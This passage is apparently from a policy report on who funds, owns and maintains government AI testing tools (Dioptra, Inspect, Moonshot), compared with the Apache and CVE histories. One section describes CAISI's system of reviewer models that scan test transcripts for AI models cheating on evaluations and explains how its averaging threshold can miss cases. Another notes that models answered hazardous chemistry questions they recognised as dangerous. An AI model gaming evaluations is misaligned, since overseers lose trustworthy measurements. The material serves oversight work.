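Work by US federal employees has no copyright in the United States. The contractors' code is copyrighted, and they assigned or licensed those rights to NIST. NIST releases what it holds under CC BY 4.0, a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone copy, change and sell the code if they credit the source. A foreign government could therefore fork Dioptra about as freely as it could fork Inspect.

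A NIST spokesperson told SC Media that open-source development of Dioptra began in 2022 and that the software was in a preliminary "alpha" state until 26 July 2024 (*NIST releases open source platform for AI safety testing*). The release that day helped NIST meet President Biden's executive order on AI safety. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but NIST kept working on the software. Version 1.1.0 appears to date from 2026, because NIST uploaded it with a version of the packaging program uv that came out early that year. NIST says development is continuing.

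NIST presented version 1.0.0 of Dioptra as a tool for machine-learning security researchers, but now presents it as a way to assess whether AI is trustworthy in general, including whether it is fair and protects privacy. Dioptra still lacks some basic functions. Version 1.1.0 has user accounts, but NIST lists access controls as "coming soon", and their absence could deter organisations that want several teams to share one installation.

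Dioptra's version number has changed far less often than Inspect's. This may not be a sign of neglect, since software that runs models locally has fewer company interfaces to keep up with. NIST expects companies to use Dioptra during development, buyers before a purchase and auditors afterwards, but its description doesn't name any organisation that does so, which makes outside use harder to judge.

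### What Congress pays for

In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become CAISI, which NIST (2025) said would remain inside the agency. By late October 2026 it had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Most documents about its budget and methods still call it CAISI.

For the 2026 fiscal year, which ended in September, Congress told NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research, according to Federal Budget IQ. Up to $10 million of this was for CAISI, with no minimum. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives a slightly higher figure of $11.0 million and describes a large increase in the administration's request for 2027. The table combines its figures with those in NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*.

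| Millions of dollars | 2026 | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | 11.0 | 28.0 |
| NIST's other AI work | 45.0 | 45.0 |
| All NIST laboratory programmes | 843.9 | 729.2 |
| NIST total, without projects that Congress added | 1,183.9 | 854.0 |

CAISI would get the whole increase for AI, while NIST's laboratories as a group would lose 14% of their funding. Dioptra came from the cybersecurity centre, so its funding probably comes either from the budget for other AI work, which would stay level, or from the cybersecurity programme's budget, which would fall from $88.0 million to $85.0 million.

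NIST also asked for 34 more AI posts, which would bring the total to 127. Across its laboratory programmes, posts fell by 8%, from 2,675 in 2025 to 2,450 in 2026. Staff time rose slightly over the same period, from the equivalent of 2,218 full-time workers to a planned 2,281, so many of the lost posts may have been vacant. The budget does not list CAISI's staff separately.

The request is only a proposal. In November 2026, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, still put CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget.

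No statute had established CAISI by the summer of 2026, so a commerce secretary could reshape it, as Lutnick did. On 25 June the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill to establish CAISI in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorise up to $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, but Congress would still have to vote each year to provide the money.

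The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to make it $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much CAISI needed. He also withdrew a proposal to remove the bill's cap on how many technical experts CAISI could hire. The cap could matter as much as the money, since CAISI might one day have to maintain a framework. The bill still needed approval from the full House and the Senate.

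CAISI's leadership has been unstable too. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head, as Bennet reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that findings could be softened or withheld as a result, while supporters think the arrangement could bring CAISI more influence and money.

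The same story reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. NIST has published guidance under the centre's new name, including a draft on measuring how much AI helps people carry out a task. But guidance can't replace test results. If CAISI keeps its scores private, outsiders can't compare them with AISI's, even though both institutes use the same framework.

### How CAISI uses Inspect and Inspect Evals

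In *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), CAISI says it uses the Inspect framework to run evaluations. It had tested too many models for people to read every transcript, so it built a system on Inspect to look for cheating, such as a model solving a task in a way the test's designers did not intend.

The system gives three reviewing models the transcript and a list of known ways to cheat on that test, with examples of what should and should not count. They also receive the original score and information about the proper solution. Each model reports any cheating it finds, with a confidence from 1 to 10, a reason and the numbers of the relevant messages. CAISI averages the confidence scores, and it reported the cases with an average of at least 5.

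If the three reviewers gave 8, 6 and 3, the average would be 5.7 and the case would count. Scores of 9, 2 and 2 average 4.3, so the case would not count even if the first reviewer had spotted real cheating that the other two missed. A lower threshold would catch more of these cases but give people more false alarms to check.

Meridian's Scout, which also analyses Inspect transcripts, came out in September 2025, less than three months before CAISI published its account. CAISI may have started its own system before Scout was available, but the two teams built similar tools on the same framework. In the account, CAISI describes its system in enough detail for others to imitate it but does not mention releasing the code.

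One of the tests in that work was Cybench, which has 40 tasks from four hacking competitions, according to Inspect Evals' *Cybench*. Michael Schmatz, an AISI engineer, wrote in a statement for Arcadia Impact that CAISI had based its version on the public copy in Inspect Evals. This saved CAISI from converting the tasks itself, but any fault in the public copy could have passed into the American version. Schmatz's statement supported a request for money, but he had no obvious reason to invent such a specific claim.

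CAISI has made contributions in return that help other testers, but they do not add to the number of people who can repair Inspect. Two of its staff sent the maintainers of Inspect Evals detailed complaints in 2025. Another AISI engineer, Art O'Cathain, said that fault reports and requests from users of Inspect Evals had helped guide the development of Inspect itself. CAISI has also drafted guidance on running automated tests of language models, according to Executive Gov.

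### A national framework or a shared one

With its own framework, CAISI could decide when to release changes, support new models before a test and keep sensitive features private. It could also fix bugs without asking a foreign institute to accept a pull request. This matters because CAISI tests for risks to national security and may have little time. According to Founders Pledge, President Trump ordered the government in June 2026 to test advanced models' hacking abilities before release, with up to 30 days of early access.

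But CAISI would have to pay for that control every year. If it hired eight engineers to maintain a framework, at a total cost of $250,000 each, it would spend $2 million a year, which is a fifth of a $10 million budget or 7% of the $28 million the administration requested. Much of the work would duplicate what AISI and Meridian already do, such as writing provider code for the same companies' models.

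A national tool would not guarantee continuity either. CAISI has had three names and several heads since the start of 2025. Dioptra has had more continuity in an older part of NIST, where the same few people worked on it for years. If the United States built a second framework, it might last longer in NIST's permanent laboratories than in CAISI, but its engineers would then be further from the people running the tests.

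Sharing Inspect also makes it easier for CAISI and AISI to work together, because each can read the other's logs without converting them. NIST's list of news includes a joint exercise by the two institutes. They still need to use the same versions and settings, and CAISI has adopted a shared results format that can record these. However, a fault in Inspect could give both institutes the same wrong score, and officials might mistake their agreement for confirmation.

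Foreign policy could also strain the arrangement. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" as one of the centre's tasks. Other governments might hesitate to depend on a framework from a body with that task. American officials could have similar doubts about relying on Britain, although they can read all of Inspect's code and keep their own copy.

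CAISI can keep control of its tests without owning the framework. In October 2026 the company Scale AI published DualChem, the first benchmark from its partnership with CAISI. It has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or harmful purposes. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the data had to stay private because models learn widely distributed tests, and that the government had chosen the subject (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026).

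Scale tested about 30 models, which answered around half of the questions correctly on average. They usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous. Private questions like these could run on a shared framework, as AISI's private packages already do. But CAISI would then depend on Scale for the questions. Meta, whose models governments also test, bought 49% of Scale in 2025.

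*NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that NIST has started another testing programme, which will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. NIST therefore risks duplicating its own work as well as work done across the Atlantic.

### What CAISI could do without AISI

If AISI stopped supporting Inspect, CAISI would have trouble when it next tested a model that needed new provider code. With 30 days of access, it would not have time to build a replacement framework.

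The quickest solution would be a private fork covering only what CAISI needed, such as provider code for about five companies and one kind of sandbox. CAISI's staff have already built software on Inspect, so they would have a starting point. They could ask AI companies to help with the provider code, but would then have to check that no company had favoured its own models. A narrow fork would also do little for the other governments and researchers who use Inspect.

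CAISI could instead pay Meridian to maintain a public version. CAISI would need an ordinary contract or a grant to do this, because the kind of research agreement it has with Scale lets a federal agency share staff and equipment but not pay its partner. NIST has paid contractors to write open-source software before, for Dioptra.

Either plan would probably have to start with money CAISI already had. In June 2026 NIST was preparing its budget request for fiscal 2028, which begins in October 2027. An agency that found a new need mid-year could wait more than a year for Congress to fund it, and until then would have to take engineers or money from other work.

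Moving to Dioptra would take longest because CAISI would need code to connect to model providers, secure sandboxes for agents and new versions of tests such as Cybench. Dioptra can import existing Python packages, so NIST might be able to run Inspect inside it and track the experiments with Dioptra's snapshots. Someone would still have to maintain Inspect.

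## Singapore: AI Verify and Moonshot under a foundation with company members

Dioptra and Inspect belong directly to government bodies. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, has put its testing tools into a separate company, the AI Verify Foundation, and given technology firms votes on the tools' direction. Several of these firms sell AI models that people can test with the foundation's software. IMDA still owns the foundation and seems to do much of the programming.

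### Two tools for different kinds of AI

IMDA released the older tool, AI Verify, for an international trial in May 2022 and published its code in June 2023. It tests what the foundation calls traditional AI, such as a model that decides who gets a loan. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Toolkit* lists tests of fairness, explainability and robustness. A fairness test might look at applicants who went on to repay and find that the model had approved 90% of the men but 80% of the women. An explainability test estimates which facts about an applicant most affected the decision, and a robustness test checks whether small changes to the input change the decision.

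AI Verify also has a checklist about how an organisation manages its AI, based on 11 principles such as transparency and human oversight. The organisation fills in the checklist itself, and the software combines it with the test results in one report. According to IMDA's *About artificial intelligence (AI)*, the software works on most models that classify or predict from tabular or image data. It can't test language models, and IMDA does not promise that a tested system is safe.

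Project Moonshot, which the foundation launched in May 2024, tests language models and the applications that companies build on them. It is unrelated to Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models. Moonshot runs fixed tests and helps with red-teaming, in which a person or a program tries to provoke a model into misbehaving. A bank could use AI Verify for its loan model and Moonshot for its customer-service chatbot.

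### One Moonshot test from problem set to report

A Moonshot test is called a recipe. AI Verify Foundation's *aiverify-moonshot*, the download page for an early version, includes one in full. This recipe measures how often a model produces toxic text when given the start of a toxic sentence.

The tester first connects Moonshot to a model. Moonshot already includes the code to connect to models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, so the tester only supplies an access key. A bank testing its own chatbot has to write a short connector.

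Moonshot then fits each prompt from the recipe's dataset into a template that asks the model to complete the sentence. A separate classifier program checks the replies for toxicity and produces a score from 0 to 100, which Moonshot converts to a grade. In this recipe, 0 to 19 is an A, 20 to 39 is a B, and so on down to E.

The grades are easy to read, but they can hide large differences between chatbots and exaggerate small ones. Suppose the score is the percentage of replies to 500 prompts that the classifier marks as toxic. A chatbot with five toxic replies scores 1 and gets an A. Another with 95 scores 19 and also gets an A, while a third with 100 scores 20 and gets a B. The second and third are almost the same, and the 95% confidence interval for the 19% result, about 15.6% to 22.4%, includes the cutoff between their grades. Whoever sets that cutoff can change how a product looks to buyers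 without changing the scorer.

Moonshot finally produces a web page with charts, and a data file with every prompt and reply, much like Inspect's log.

Other recipes have a right answer. AI Verify Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives an example about local knowledge, in which the model must decide whether nasi lemak is an Indian dish of coconut rice with braised chicken. The right answer is no, because the dish is Malay. Few foreign test collections would include a question like this, which is one reason for a small country to maintain its own tests even if it borrows the framework. Moonshot also borrows many tests. A primer from the AI Verify Foundation (2024) mentions HELM, a Stanford University collection, and BIG-bench, which Google organised.

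### What IMDA owns and what the companies vote on

The AI Verify Foundation is a not-for-profit company and a wholly owned subsidiary of IMDA, according to its *About the Foundation*. Scam.SG's *AI Verify Foundation Ltd*, which reproduces company registry data, lists it as a public company limited by guarantee, registered on 31 May 2023. Such a company has members instead of shareholders. The members promise to pay a fixed sum if it closes, and in return they have legal powers over it.

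The foundation's charter describes firms that join as "industry partners" under contract and states that they have no rights as members of the company under Singapore's Companies Act. IMDA presumably holds those rights alone, so it could replace the foundation's directors without the firms' consent.

The AI Verify Foundation's charter sets out two classes of contractual membership, premier and general. Each premier member appoints one representative to a governing committee and has one vote there. General members have no vote. The premier members elect the committee's chair, who can appoint extra non-voting representatives.

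The foundation had nine premier members in November 2026. Most of them sell AI or something that goes with it.

| Premier member | What it sells |
|---|---|
| Google | Its own Gemini models |
| Microsoft | Access to its own models and OpenAI's |
| AWS (Amazon) | Access to its own models and other companies' |
| IBM | Its own Granite models |
| Salesforce | AI agents for sales and customer service |
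| Red Hat, which IBM owns | Software for running models |
| Dell | Servers for AI |
| Resaro | Testing of AI systems |
| IMDA | Nothing here; it is the government's representative |

IMDA, the government's agency, has one of the nine votes, while IBM and Red Hat together have two. A meeting needs six representatives to make decisions by majority, so with only six present, four companies could carry a vote without IMDA. Six companies could amend the charter.

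The charter doesn't make clear how much these votes matter. It makes the committee responsible for "providing guidance on the development and setting the direction of" the foundation's product roadmap, its plan for future features. This could mean that the committee sets the direction, or only that it advises whoever does. In 2023, IMDA wrote that premier members would set AI Verify's strategic direction and roadmap, which supports the first reading. But as the foundation's owner, IMDA could probably make the final decision in a serious dispute.

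The charter does not set a membership fee. It leaves each member's obligations to a separate agreement with the foundation, and the foundation's FAQ doesn't mention a price. It is therefore unclear whether member companies pay for the tools, or how much IMDA spends on them. IMDA and the foundation plan to cover part of some companies' bills for having their AI applications tested, but that money would not pay for repairs to Moonshot.

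The charter also lacks a conflict-of-interest rule. It does not require a Google representative, for example, to declare an interest or sit out a vote on adding a test to Moonshot that Gemini does badly on. The separate agreements could include such a rule, but committee meetings are confidential unless the committee decides otherwise, so outsiders could not tell whether members followed it.

### Who writes and reviews the code

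Writing and accepting code are separate from voting on the roadmap, so a company's vote does not let it change a scorer. A technical committee might oversee the code work, but the charter says only that the governing committee will form one "at an appropriate time".

Government programmers seem to write much of the code. IMDA says in its introduction to the newest version of Moonshot that the agency developed and launched it. For AI Verify, Exceeds AI, a site that automatically summarises programmers' activity, credits Leong Peck Yoke, whose account name begins with "imda", with a lot of work between October 2024 and August 2025, including tests, security improvements and much of the system that manages plugins. An automatic summary of one person's work is weak evidence about a whole team, but it is consistent with IMDA's account of Moonshot.

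Companies have also contributed to Moonshot. Its launch partners included the software company DataRobot, the telecoms company Singtel and two Chinese research groups that build models (the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Alibaba's Damo Academy). DataRobot quotes Ong Chen Hui, then chair of the governing committee, as saying that Moonshot "would not have been possible" without such partners. *H2O.ai collaborates with the AI Verify Foundation* describes a later agreement for H2O.ai, which sells AI software, to supply Moonshot with tests and code.

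None of these companies is a premier member, so the firms known to have supplied material for Moonshot are mostly different from those that vote on its future. Resaro, however, has a vote and also worked with the foundation on the current AI Verify toolkit.

The number of outside contributors is harder to establish because the foundation names partner companies but does not publish a count of accepted pull requests by employer. The charter lets anyone submit code, including non-members. Contributors must sign a statement that they have the right to submit their code, and they license it under Apache 2.0, which is about as permissive as Inspect's MIT licence but also covers patents. The original Moonshot has a guide for contributors. For the newer version, IMDA asks would-be contributors to email its support team, which may make it harder for newcomers to get started.

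Programmers can avoid the approval process by writing a plugin for AI Verify, because users can install plugins the foundation had no part in. Programmers can also fork the code. AI Singapore, a national research programme, has a copy of Moonshot on GitHub that lets users ask for tests in ordinary language.

### The state of the tools in 2026

In April 2025 the foundation merged AI Verify with Veritas, a toolkit for checking AI in finance, so that banks could use the same software for general tests and those of Singapore's financial regulator. piwheels' *aiverify-test-engine*, a list of releases up to mid-September 2025, shows version 2.0.0 of AI Verify's core package on 17 April, a small update on 29 April and version 2.1.0 on 28 August. IMDA also extended the checklist to generative AI that year and published a guide to how it matches NIST's guidance, which should save work for companies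 that operate in both Singapore and the United States.

Moonshot now exists in two versions. The original's code last changed on 3 February 2026, at version 0.7.6 with a beta label, according to the index entry for AI Verify Foundation's *Moonshot* (2023). depscope's *aiverify-moonshot* lists 25 published versions, an average of just over one a month between the launch and that change. Inspect had 109 releases in the first ten months of 2026. Moonshot's slower pace probably means fewer unexpected changes for users but a longer wait for support for new models. Moonshot requires Python 3.11, which will stop getting security fixes in October 2027.

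By May 2026 IMDA had released the newer version, which it describes as ready for general use. It runs in a Docker container, and one command starts a set of tests, so a company can repeat them automatically whenever it changes its chatbot. The first tests are designed for applications that answer questions and cover the four risks in IMDA's voluntary *Starter Kit* for testing such applications: false statements, undesirable content, data leaks and vulnerability to attack. The results also feed into AI Verify's reports. IMDA did not mention closing the original version in its introduction to the new one, so users can't be sure how long anyone will keep repairing it.

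The index entry for the original Moonshot listed only two open issues in February. That could reflect good maintenance, or it could mean that few people use the software enough to find its faults. Depscope counted 26 downloads in a week, or about 340 a quarter, while one version of Inspect had 1.5 million in a quarter. The gap is enormous, though the comparison is somewhat unfair to Moonshot because automated systems inflate Inspect's figure and Moonshot's excludes people who copy the code directly or use the newer version.

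More organisations have taken part in the foundation's other activities. More than 30 joined a 2025 pilot that paired companies using generative AI with specialist testers, according to AI Verify Foundation's *News*. These organisations are not necessarily Moonshot users. Participants in the programme that followed may use other software, and the foundation asks those who do to explain why. The foundation has also begun to accredit testing firms. Its news page has several items about these programmes but only one about Moonshot, the announcement of its launch. The foundation still promotes both AI Verify and Moonshot on its front page.

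### Whether the companies have made the tools last longer

Company members could help a tool last longer by paying for it, lending engineers or forming a group of users who would object if the government dropped it. The foundation's record best supports the lending of engineers, since DataRobot, H2O.ai and Resaro all offered technical help. There is no public evidence that fees pay for maintenance. If IMDA withdrew, the charter would not oblige the eight companies to take over, and their contracts would be with an IMDA subsidiary.

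Membership also changes. PR Newswire's *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation* (2023) reported seven premier members at the start, including Aicadium, an AI company set up by the state investor Temasek. Aicadium was still listed in late 2024, but by November 2026 it was no longer listed and AWS, Dell and Resaro had joined. IMDA has been a member throughout, which is the obvious reason to expect the tools to continue.

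The risk from company votes is mainly that members could steer the roadmap, for example by leaving a subject off it, which a review of the code would not reveal. Any influence would be hard to detect. The newest Moonshot can read and write files in Amazon's S3 storage, and IMDA provides a separate guide for running it on an Amazon service, while asking volunteers to supply guides for other companies' platforms. AWS has a vote on the roadmap, but it is also the largest cloud company, so IMDA may just have started where most users were. Published minutes would help show whether AWS influenced these choices.

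Resaro's position is awkward for a different reason. It sells testing, so free tools could either bring it clients or replace its services. It also has a vote on the strategy of a body that accredits testing firms, possibly including Resaro or its rivals. April Chin, its co-chief executive, told TechNode Global that Resaro was both a premier member and an independent assurance provider, and presented the two roles as compatible. Resaro has also called the foundation a neutral space for sharing ideas, much as the foundation describes itself. Neither Resaro nor the foundation has publicly explained how the committee would handle a vote that affected a member's own business.

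Users have some protection because they can read every recipe, change its grading scale and add tests the committee did not choose. A large bank might do that, but a small firm that runs the standard tests and shows its customers an A grade would be relying on choices its own AI supplier may have helped to make.

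## Two older cases: the NCSA web server and the CVE list of software flaws

Inspect and Moonshot have been public only since 2024, so there is little evidence of what happens when a government stops maintaining an AI testing tool. Two older projects that the US government funded give some idea. In 1995 users took over development of the popular NCSA web server after its author had left the centre that published it. In 2025 the government extended the contract for the CVE list, the main public list of software flaws, only hours before it was due to run out.

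### How users took over a stalled web server

A web server is a program that sends a website's pages to visitors. Rob McCool wrote one at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA), a US-funded centre at the University of Illinois. By February 1995 it was the most popular on the web, according to a history from the Apache HTTP Server Project, but development had stalled because McCool had left in mid-1994. Roy Fielding, an early Apache programmer, recalled in his 1998 slides *Once upon a time ... mid 1994* that the company later called Netscape had hired McCool.

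The people who ran websites carried on without him, writing their own fixes and sharing them on a public mailing list as patches, which are files of changes to a program's code. This was inefficient because anyone who wanted one person's crash fix and another's security fix had to find both patches and check that they worked together.

A small group then agreed by private email to coordinate the changes. Two members, Brian Behlendorf and Cliff Skolnick, set up a mailing list for the work. The group had eight members at first, according to the Apache Software Foundation, and published its first version in April 1995. Early versions were mostly sets of patches to NCSA's last release, and according to legend the name Apache came from "a patchy server". Within about a year, Apache had overtaken NCSA's server.

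The group didn't need NCSA's permission because McCool's code was in the public domain, which gave users even more freedom than Inspect's MIT licence does. It didn't have to recruit programmers either, because its members were already repairing the server for their own websites. They had little reason to keep their repairs secret, and once they shared a fix, they no longer had to add it again to every new version. Apache started as patches to software people already ran, so switching to it took little effort.

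Inspect's users may be less ready to take over. Two programmers had opened most of the pull requests by August 2025, so few others had much practice changing the code. Allaire's departure from AISI was less of a break than McCool's from NCSA, because Allaire's new organisation still maintains add-ons to Inspect. Apache is also an unusually successful fork, and the accounts of its origins come from the people who made it work. People rarely write histories of failed forks, so Apache shows that users can rescue a project but is weak evidence of how often they do.

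### The night the CVE contract nearly lapsed

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list gives each publicly known software flaw a number so that people know they are discussing the same one. CVE-2024-43573, for example, is a flaw in Microsoft Windows. MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation, runs the list under contract to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA is separate from CAISI, the AI testing centre. More than 530 other organisations, including software companies and national agencies, can assign the numbers, according to Government Executive's *A crucial cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (2026).

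On 15 April 2025 Yosry Barsoum, a vice-president of MITRE, told CVE's board that the contract would expire the next day. His letter leaked almost immediately, a board member wrote in runZero's *CVE Marches On* (2025). MITRE said the existing records would stay online but it would add no new ones, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025). Without new records, companies would have had to watch many other sources for flaws, and might have taken longer to fix dangerous ones.

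CISA extended the contract late that night by using an option already in it, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025). Matt Hartman, a senior CISA official, later denied that money had been short and called the problem "a contract administration issue". Another official blamed a broad review of the agency's contracts. They may be right, but the difference would have mattered little to users, because a late signature could have stopped new entries as easily as a lack of money. People close to the programme told KrebsOnSecurity that its funding had been settled at the last minute before.

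### The alternatives, and who pays now

On 16 April, members of CVE's board announced a nonprofit, the CVE Foundation, to continue the work without depending on one government. They had not published a funding plan, and the foundation's website was less than a day old. If CISA had let the contract lapse, the foundation probably could not have taken over that week.

The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has made more progress. In November 2025 it became a "root", a body that supervises some of the organisations that assign CVE numbers. By August 2026 it supervised 20 of them, including eight that had moved from MITRE, according to *Comment l'ENISA est devenue un pivot du programme CVE en neuf mois* (Bada, 2026). One Dutch group, DIVD, explained in *We have moved to ENISA as its Root CNA* that its relationship with MITRE was good, but that American budget cuts had shown the danger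 of relying on one organisation in one country. ENISA also runs a European database of flaws, but the database uses CVE numbers, so Europe still depends on the American programme.

The extension lasted 11 months, and people in the field expected another crisis in March 2026. At a meeting that January, the CVE Board (2026) heard that there was no "funding cliff" in March and that plans extended well beyond then. CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the contract, according to CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026). Pete Allor, a board member and co-founder of the CVE Foundation, understood that CVE had previously competed for whatever was left in CISA's budget but now had guaranteed money. The foundation began to reconsider its plans.

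MITRE keeps the contract secret even from the board, and refused one member's repeated requests to see it. An anonymous source told CSO Online it was "a mystery contract with a mystery number". Board members are meant to represent users, but without the contract they can't check how secure the funding is. The board mostly gives advice, and MITRE makes the final decisions about how to run the programme.

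Public records give only a rough idea of what the CVE list costs to run. KrebsOnSecurity reported an award of about $40 million for 2024. The contract database HigherGov puts the maximum value of that order at $57.8 million over nearly two years, but the order also covered engineering and purchasing advice, as well as a related list of types of software weakness. A later order in HigherGov covers only CVE support and is worth $8.2 million from September 2025 to August 2026. That is probably closer to the list's annual cost, although CISA may have paid for some of the work in other ways.

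In July 2026 the House Rules Committee blocked a vote on a proposal to put the programme into law, and in August CISA was still the only federal sponsor. Starks (2026) reported in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* that in September CISA promised to support CVE "into the foreseeable future" and published a plan to improve its records. More than 67,000 new entries had appeared that year by mid-September, partly because AI helps people find flaws. Tom Alrich, who works on software identifiers, complained that the plan would not fix the growing share of records that computers can't match to a product.

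### What a fork of an evaluation framework would need

If AISI announced that it would stop maintaining Inspect, its users could start a fork within minutes by copying the repository, including the project's public history. The MIT licence fully permits this, but everything after that step would be harder.

A fork of Inspect would first need maintainers, which the licence doesn't provide. Apache's founders could work on their server alongside their ordinary jobs, but Inspect has a new release every few days. The fork would need people who could respond within days when a company changed its interface, and at least one who understood sandbox security. Before any disagreement arose, the new maintainers would also have to decide who could accept pull requests and publish releases.

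Next they would need access to models. Anyone can buy an access key for most public models, but a company may give a government institute a new model weeks before its release. That access comes from an agreement with the institute, so the fork's maintainers would not inherit it. They might not see a model until the day it went on sale, too late to help a government test it before release. A government could solve this by lending the fork an engineer who already had access.

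The maintainers would also need somewhere to test their changes. The repository includes many of the automatic tests, but a fork does not come with the owner's passwords, access keys or computers. The maintainers would need their own accounts with each AI company and machines for the different kinds of sandbox. If a full check called models from ten companies at $2 per company, and the maintainers ran it 20 times a week, they would spend about $21,000 a year, not counting salaries.

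The fork would also need its own name, because the licence does not transfer the name Inspect. Apache avoided this problem by choosing a new name. CVE would be harder to replace because its name is valuable and the contractor, MITRE, holds the trademark, according to MITRE's *Contacting the CVE Program*. Even CISA might need MITRE's consent to move the list elsewhere under the same name. A government that hires outsiders to maintain a test tool can prevent this by keeping the name and the publishing accounts itself, or by requiring the contractor to hand them over.

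Users would then have to agree on one successor. For example, basic upkeep might take three engineers, and ten organisations might each offer half an engineer's time. A single fork would then have five engineers, enough for upkeep and some improvements, but if the organisations split evenly between two forks, each would have only two and a half and fall behind. The forks could also repair the same scorer in different ways, so governments using different forks could no longer compare results. A licence that allows forking allows any number of forks, so it doesn't determine which should survive. CVE's users face a similar risk, since two competing lists could give the same flaw different numbers.

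Old logs would cause the least trouble at first, because the copied code includes the part that reads them and reading a log does not require a connection to any AI company. The licence therefore protects a government's ability to review its past tests, provided it has kept the logs and a computer that can run the software. Problems would start if the fork changed the log format and dropped the old reader, or if AISI resumed work and changed its own format differently. The maintainers could reduce that risk by keeping a set of old logs and checking that every new release can open them.

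### Four ways to pay for the upkeep

A contract with one government is the simplest arrangement. One customer sets the priorities and one organisation is responsible for the work. For CVE this has lasted more than 26 years, but every year depended on a renewal. After the scare, funding was among the main worries of the organisations that assign CVE numbers, according to the CVE Board (2025). The programme also lacked a visible budget for years. In *DHS*, a public-records request for the 2019 figures, Martin pointed out that the department had no separate budget item for it. Inspect Evals faced similar funding uncertainty on a much smaller scale in 2025, when AISI was paying Arcadia Impact on a three-month contract.

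Several governments could share the cost instead. Eight engineers at $250,000 each would cost $2 million a year, or $400,000 each for five governments. If one withdrew, the project would lose funding for 1.6 engineers, and the other four could cover the gap by paying $100,000 more each. It would be difficult to get any government to pay, because the licence gives the same software to governments that contribute nothing. The payers would also have to agree whose urgent repairs came first. CVE is only partial evidence for this model, because ENISA shares the work of supervision but CISA still pays MITRE to run the central programme.

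Governments may find it easier to share work than to share a budget. A second government could employ two engineers to work on Inspect without transferring money to Britain. The engineers would learn the code while AISI still maintained it, and would be ready to lead a fork if AISI stopped.

A public fund can support software that its government doesn't own. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, which began in 2022 as the Sovereign Tech Fund, pays for work on open-source software that many other programs rely on. In 2023 it committed €1 million to GNOME, a desktop system for Linux computers. A similar sum would pay for about four of the engineers in the example above for a year. A grant for an agreed piece of work would suit a large, predictable job, such as creating a stable version of Inspect that receives only security fixes. It would suit provider code less well, because that code needs repairs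 at short notice. It might also be hard to get a grant for an evaluation framework, because far fewer programs depend on these frameworks than on basic tools for encryption or networking.

A foundation can collect money from many users and continue when one of them leaves. In September 2026 the OpenJS Foundation, which supports software written in JavaScript, launched an industry-backed programme to fund CVE coordination, help for maintainers and rewards for people who find flaws. But setting up a foundation doesn't guarantee income, as the CVE Foundation's first days showed. Companies have votes in Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, but it is still unclear whether they pay for the tools' upkeep.

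CISA has argued against handing CVE to a private body, saying that companies would put shareholders ahead of national security. The agency was defending its own role, and a nonprofit foundation has no shareholders. Still, the concern applies strongly to AI testing, where the companies best able to fund a foundation are the ones whose models it would help to test. Capping each company's share of the budget and barring donors from voting on scorers would help, but both would probably make it harder to raise money.

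### Where the comparison breaks down

NCSA's server was still the most popular on the web more than six months after McCool left, so users had time to notice the problem, find one another and organise. An unmaintained evaluation framework would start losing access to models much sooner, because it depends on interfaces that AI companies can change at any time. If MITRE stopped work on the CVE list, the old entries would remain useful and the harm would come from the missing new ones, whereas parts of an unmaintained framework that used to work would fail.

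Coding agents can write many routine repairs, so a fork of Inspect could be easier to maintain than Apache was. Someone would still have to check the repairs, which is harder for a test than for a web server. A webmaster could usually see whether a page had loaded, but a faulty scorer can run without errors and produce a believable number, so a fork's users might rely on wrong scores for months before anyone noticed.

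The people who pooled their patches in 1995 all wanted the server to work. AI companies want reliable tools too, but they benefit when a test makes their own models look safe. CVE is a closer match, because software companies can assign numbers to flaws in their own products and may be embarrassed by them. MITRE therefore accepts requests directly from people who find flaws as well as from the companies that make the products. A fork of Inspect could similarly let anyone who finds a fault in a company's provider code report it to a maintainer with no ties to that company.

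## What the cases show about independence and reliance on one institute

Most of these tools have maintainers with ties to someone who might have a stake in the test results. Some depend on AI companies, and others on ministers who want AI companies to invest in their country.

| Case | Owner | Who writes the code | Who pays, and for how long | Role of AI companies | What happened under strain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
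| Inspect | AISI | A small core team and outside contributors | AISI, donors and contributors' employers; no published end date | Use it and contribute | Its creator left AISI, and releases continued |
| Inspect Evals | AISI | Generality Labs and approved contributors | AISI and donors, on a three-month budget in late 2025; current terms not public | Their researchers wrote some of the tests | Donors covered a shortfall, and the project later restricted outside code |
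| Petri | Meridian, in practice | Meridian and AISI's Red Team | Not public | Anthropic built it and still uses it | No known strain since the 2026 transfer |
| Dioptra | NIST | NIST staff and contractors | Congress, year by year | None known | Work continued after the president revoked the order it had served |
| AI Verify and Moonshot | A foundation that IMDA owns | Apparently IMDA for the most part, with company partners | Probably IMDA; no published term | Companies, most of them AI suppliers, have eight of nine votes on the roadmap | A founding member left, and IMDA stayed |
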